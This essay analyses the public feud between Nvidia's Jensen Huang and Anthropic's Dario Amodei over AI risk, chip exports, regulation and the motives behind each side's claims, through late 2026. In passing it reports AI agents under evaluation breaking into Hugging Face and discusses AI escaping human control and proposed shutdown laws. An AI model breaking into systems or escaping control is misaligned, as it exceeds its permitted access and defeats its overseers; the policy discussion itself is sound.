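Nvidia and Anthropic were already arguing about chip exports before Huang criticised Dario Amodei's forecasts. In spring 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to tighten its export controls, and said smugglers had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales".

A few weeks later Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Reporters asked Huang about this in Paris on 11 June. Huang said Amodei believed that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*). The last of these exaggerated Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs. Anthropic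 replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too.

Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so neither man can claim to have been proved right yet. It is also unclear whether the forecast works as advertising, because it frightens workers but may lead employers who believe it to buy Claude to save on wages.

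Amodei was angrier when he answered for himself that July, telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Huang's version of his views was an outrageous lie and a bad-faith distortion. He said he wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices. He also objected to being called a doomer, and said his father had died of a disease that became far more curable a few years later. Nvidia replied by accusing unnamed lobbyists of seeking regulatory capture against open source.

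Amodei was right on the narrow point, because Huang never produced a quote of Amodei saying that only Anthropic should build AI. But Huang had grounds for a milder complaint. Anthropic keeps its best models closed, and it justifies building them partly by arguing that safety-minded companies should be at the frontier. Competitors can reasonably take that as a claim that Anthropic deserves more trust than they do.

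The companies continued to do business, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, in "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He was answering the argument that America wins when the world runs on American technology. Huang makes this argument, but Amodei did not name him.

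In September 2026, Amodei and Huang spoke on the same stage at the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reports that Amodei compared AI to the car industry, arguing that a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record should still check that record when another carmaker has trouble with its brakes. Huang came on later and said, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations."

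Two weeks later, Huang and other executives questioned Amodei at a White House lunch about his warnings. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) takes this from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. Amodei reportedly said it was important to be honest, which amounts to denying ulterior motives, though he could be honest and still be wrong about the danger.

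### What Nvidia has at stake

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in one quarter of 2026, up 117% on the year before, according to the brokerage Webull. That is nearly $1 billion a day. If every lab stopped buying chips for six weeks, the halt would delay about $41 billion of Nvidia's revenue. A pause in training would cost Nvidia less, because labs would still need chips to run the models they already have.

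Nvidia has also committed to buying a great deal from its suppliers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April, Dwarkesh Patel cited a report that these commitments would reach $250 billion, and Huang agreed that they were "enormous". Nvidia therefore has good reason to fear a slowdown, whatever Huang thinks about the risk of extinction.

Nvidia invests in some of its customers. In September 2025 it said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and critics call such deals circular because the money can come back as chip orders. According to Axios, Huang joked to the Goldman audience that Nvidia puts in one and "a hundred comes back in". If most of the hundred comes from other investors and paying users, the money isn't simply circulating. But the joke also shows how much Nvidia gains when the labs keep spending.

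Nvidia has a less obvious interest in having many customers. A few giant labs can bargain hard or find another supplier. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, and in October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of them. But thousands of smaller companies adapting open models mostly need Nvidia. Huang argues for open models and against the idea of one company owning "God AI", and a market with many AI developers would also suit Nvidia best.

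Nvidia and Anthropic have opposite interests in chip exports to China. Nvidia wants to sell chips there, and Huang told Patel that any additional sale by the American technology industry is beneficial. Export controls help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors. Axios cites Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, as saying that one of them, Moonshot, had trained its Kimi model on Anthropic's technology.

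The newsletter Big Technology says Huang missed his best argument in that interview: AI built on American chips would be more likely to spread American values around the world. It suggests he may have been unable to say so plainly because of how China might react. If so, a person's interests can weaken his public case as well as bias it.

Nvidia can profit from fear of AI, because labs that test and monitor their models more need more of the computing power it sells. It would lose most from a long slowdown or tighter export controls, the measures Huang attacks hardest. He is much friendlier to containment, evaluation and auditing. These positions fit both his engineering argument and Nvidia's financial interests.

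Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is "talking his own book" but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, is harsher in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He calls Huang an unreliable narrator but recommends "bounded distrust", the idea that a biased speaker can still inform a listener who knows which kinds of falsehood to expect. Gordon is probably right that Huang is sincere, since Huang bet his company on AI when few others would.

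### Huang and the Trump administration

Huang has unusual access to President Trump, who "calls me in the middle of the night", he says in *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026). When Trump phoned him on stage in September and called fears of AI a hoax, Huang replied, "you saw through all of that." PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees the AI doomsayers are* treats this reply as agreement that the warnings are a hoax, which goes slightly further than what he said.

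Several government decisions have favored Nvidia. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump to discuss export controls, and told reporters that separate AI rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its most advanced, to approved customers in China. Three days later he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

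The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that Huang caused either decision. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, already favoured both policies, and other technology companies had lobbied against state laws. Nvidia also didn't get everything it wanted, since Trump excluded its newest chips and demanded a quarter of the revenue from the sales. Axios reports that by July 2026 the Commerce Department was investigating possible export violations involving Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

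Trump has also intervened for Huang personally. Huang resigned in mid-November 2026 after reports about his private life raised national-security questions. Trump publicly asked Nvidia to take him back, and the board voted unanimously to do so on 23 November (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct, and urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied with export controls. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials had spent the weekend planning his return and had given the company assurances. Nvidia's shares soared (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention*). Huang now has a personal as well as a commercial reason to avoid contradicting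 the president on AI.

### The rules Huang would accept

"We don't need any new laws" sounds like opposition to all regulation, but Huang's position is narrower than that.

- **Uses:** Governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. *Jensen Huang + Ro Khanna*, a set of private notes on a talk he gave with a Democratic congressman, has him calling for rigorous rules on applications. An AI system in a medical device or a car would have to meet the safety rules for medical devices or cars.
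- **Liability:** Companies should answer for unsafe products under the laws that already exist, and lawmakers should try those laws before writing new ones.
- **Auditors:** Outsiders should check the labs' work.
- **Closure:** A lab that cannot control its systems should shut.

At the G20 meeting in September, Huang called being left behind the "single worst outcome" for a country, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*.

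Rules for applications work well when AI causes harm through a product that already has a regulator. They would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still evaluating them and had not released them. Liability is a weak deterrent to a disaster that would cost more than the responsible company is worth, because the company could not pay full compensation, and it is no deterrent to one that would leave nobody to sue.

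Closing a lab is also difficult under existing law. Courts can order companies to stop unlawful conduct, and presidents have emergency powers, but no American regulator has clear authority to shut a lab for failing to control its models. Huang's strictest rule would probably require a new law of the kind he says is unnecessary.

Huang and Amodei agree about auditors. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, and in October the company gave six people from METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Huang and Amodei still disagree about whether to slow down while the auditors work and whether the law should require companies to have them.

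### Whether the warnings are sincere

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the week Huang spoke at Goldman Sachs. Coxon had helped train frontier models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he described the race between the two companies as a gamble with everyone's lives, according to 董. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote on X. He said that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

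Coxon had just given up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups, so greed is a poor explanation for his warning. However, a former employee who keeps shares can still profit from the company, and a dramatic exit brings attention. Coxon was also describing the beliefs of his colleagues, most of whom stayed. They may disagree with him, think they can do more good inside the company, or like the pay.

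Daniel Kokotajlo took a clearer financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that "AI 2027", which he went on to write, is accurate.

Other people give similar warnings without an AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind employee, warned in September 2026 that alignment work was falling far behind the models' abilities, 董 reports. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, though he also runs a non-profit that depends on donors who take the danger seriously. The clearest cases are Turing, Wiener and Good, who warned of the danger decades before an AI industry existed.

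The other side also includes disinterested people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who do not sell chips, reject the idea that superintelligence is about to escape human control. The argument would be much the same without the people who have a financial interest in it.

The best evidence Anthropic can offer of its sincerity is a delay that set back its own work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, which presumably costs it sales.

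The safety benefit looks small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't stopped. A cynic could call the delay publicity that required little sacrifice. The low estimate also supports the letter Klein cited, in which lab employees argued that a company can't easily slow down alone, and it makes Amodei's case for collective rules look less like an excuse.

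### What a motive can show

A statement should change a listener's mind more the likelier the speaker was to make it if it was true than if it was false. Suppose Huang would call AI safe with 95% probability if it was safe, and with 90% probability if it was dangerous. Hearing him call it safe should then multiply a listener's odds that it is safe by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. His statement would be weak evidence of safety, but it wouldn't be evidence of danger. Similarly, a warning from a lab chief who would sound the alarm either way is little evidence of danger and no evidence of safety.

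In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold the most when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to check whose interests the details of the law served, but they didn't show that the Baptists were mistaken about alcohol. In AI, one person can have both motives. Amodei may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer rules that suit Anthropic, and Huang may sincerely think AI is safe and still prefer rules that suit Nvidia.

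Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. When Huang says labs that have lost control must close, he is talking about some of his biggest customers. When Anthropic publishes examples of Claude behaving badly, its competitors can quote them against it. Even these statements are hard to judge from outside, because Huang may expect that no lab will ever meet his condition for closing, and admitting faults can make a company look trustworthy. It is usually quicker to look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either of them, such as AISI's tests.

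### What governments had done by December 2026

The Trump administration's public statements mostly resembled Huang's. Trump said existing criminal and civil law was enough. He promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, and an AI "czar", without naming anyone or giving a date, according to Hong. Before the G20 meeting, a White House official said the United States would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Webull.

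The White House lunch in September produced a statement of safety principles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it and Huang helped win the labs' support, according to Stan. If Huang objects to regulatory capture, a pact that one chief executive wrote and another promoted should worry him at least as much as Anthropic's lobbying does. Huang also led a campaign to call AI "super intelligence", and Trump made that the executive branch's preferred term.

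The administration took some specific dangers seriously. 董 reports that an executive order in June 2026 led to a clearing house for fixing software weaknesses found by frontier models. Officials could treat this as a practical security problem without accepting anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

Members of Congress from both parties proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of escaping control in a way that could cause a catastrophe. This is close to what Huang told Klein should happen to a lab that loses control.

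Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal. This is a serious objection if the list of traits is as broad as the magazine says, because the bill would then impose a long halt whether or not superintelligence was near. By then, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The original bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause.

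Other governments have included the disputed danger in their rules. New York joined California in passing a law on frontier AI in December 2025, the same month that Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws. Developers of the most capable models who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Huang would call loss of control theoretical, but the code requires a company to examine its own model before drawing that conclusion.
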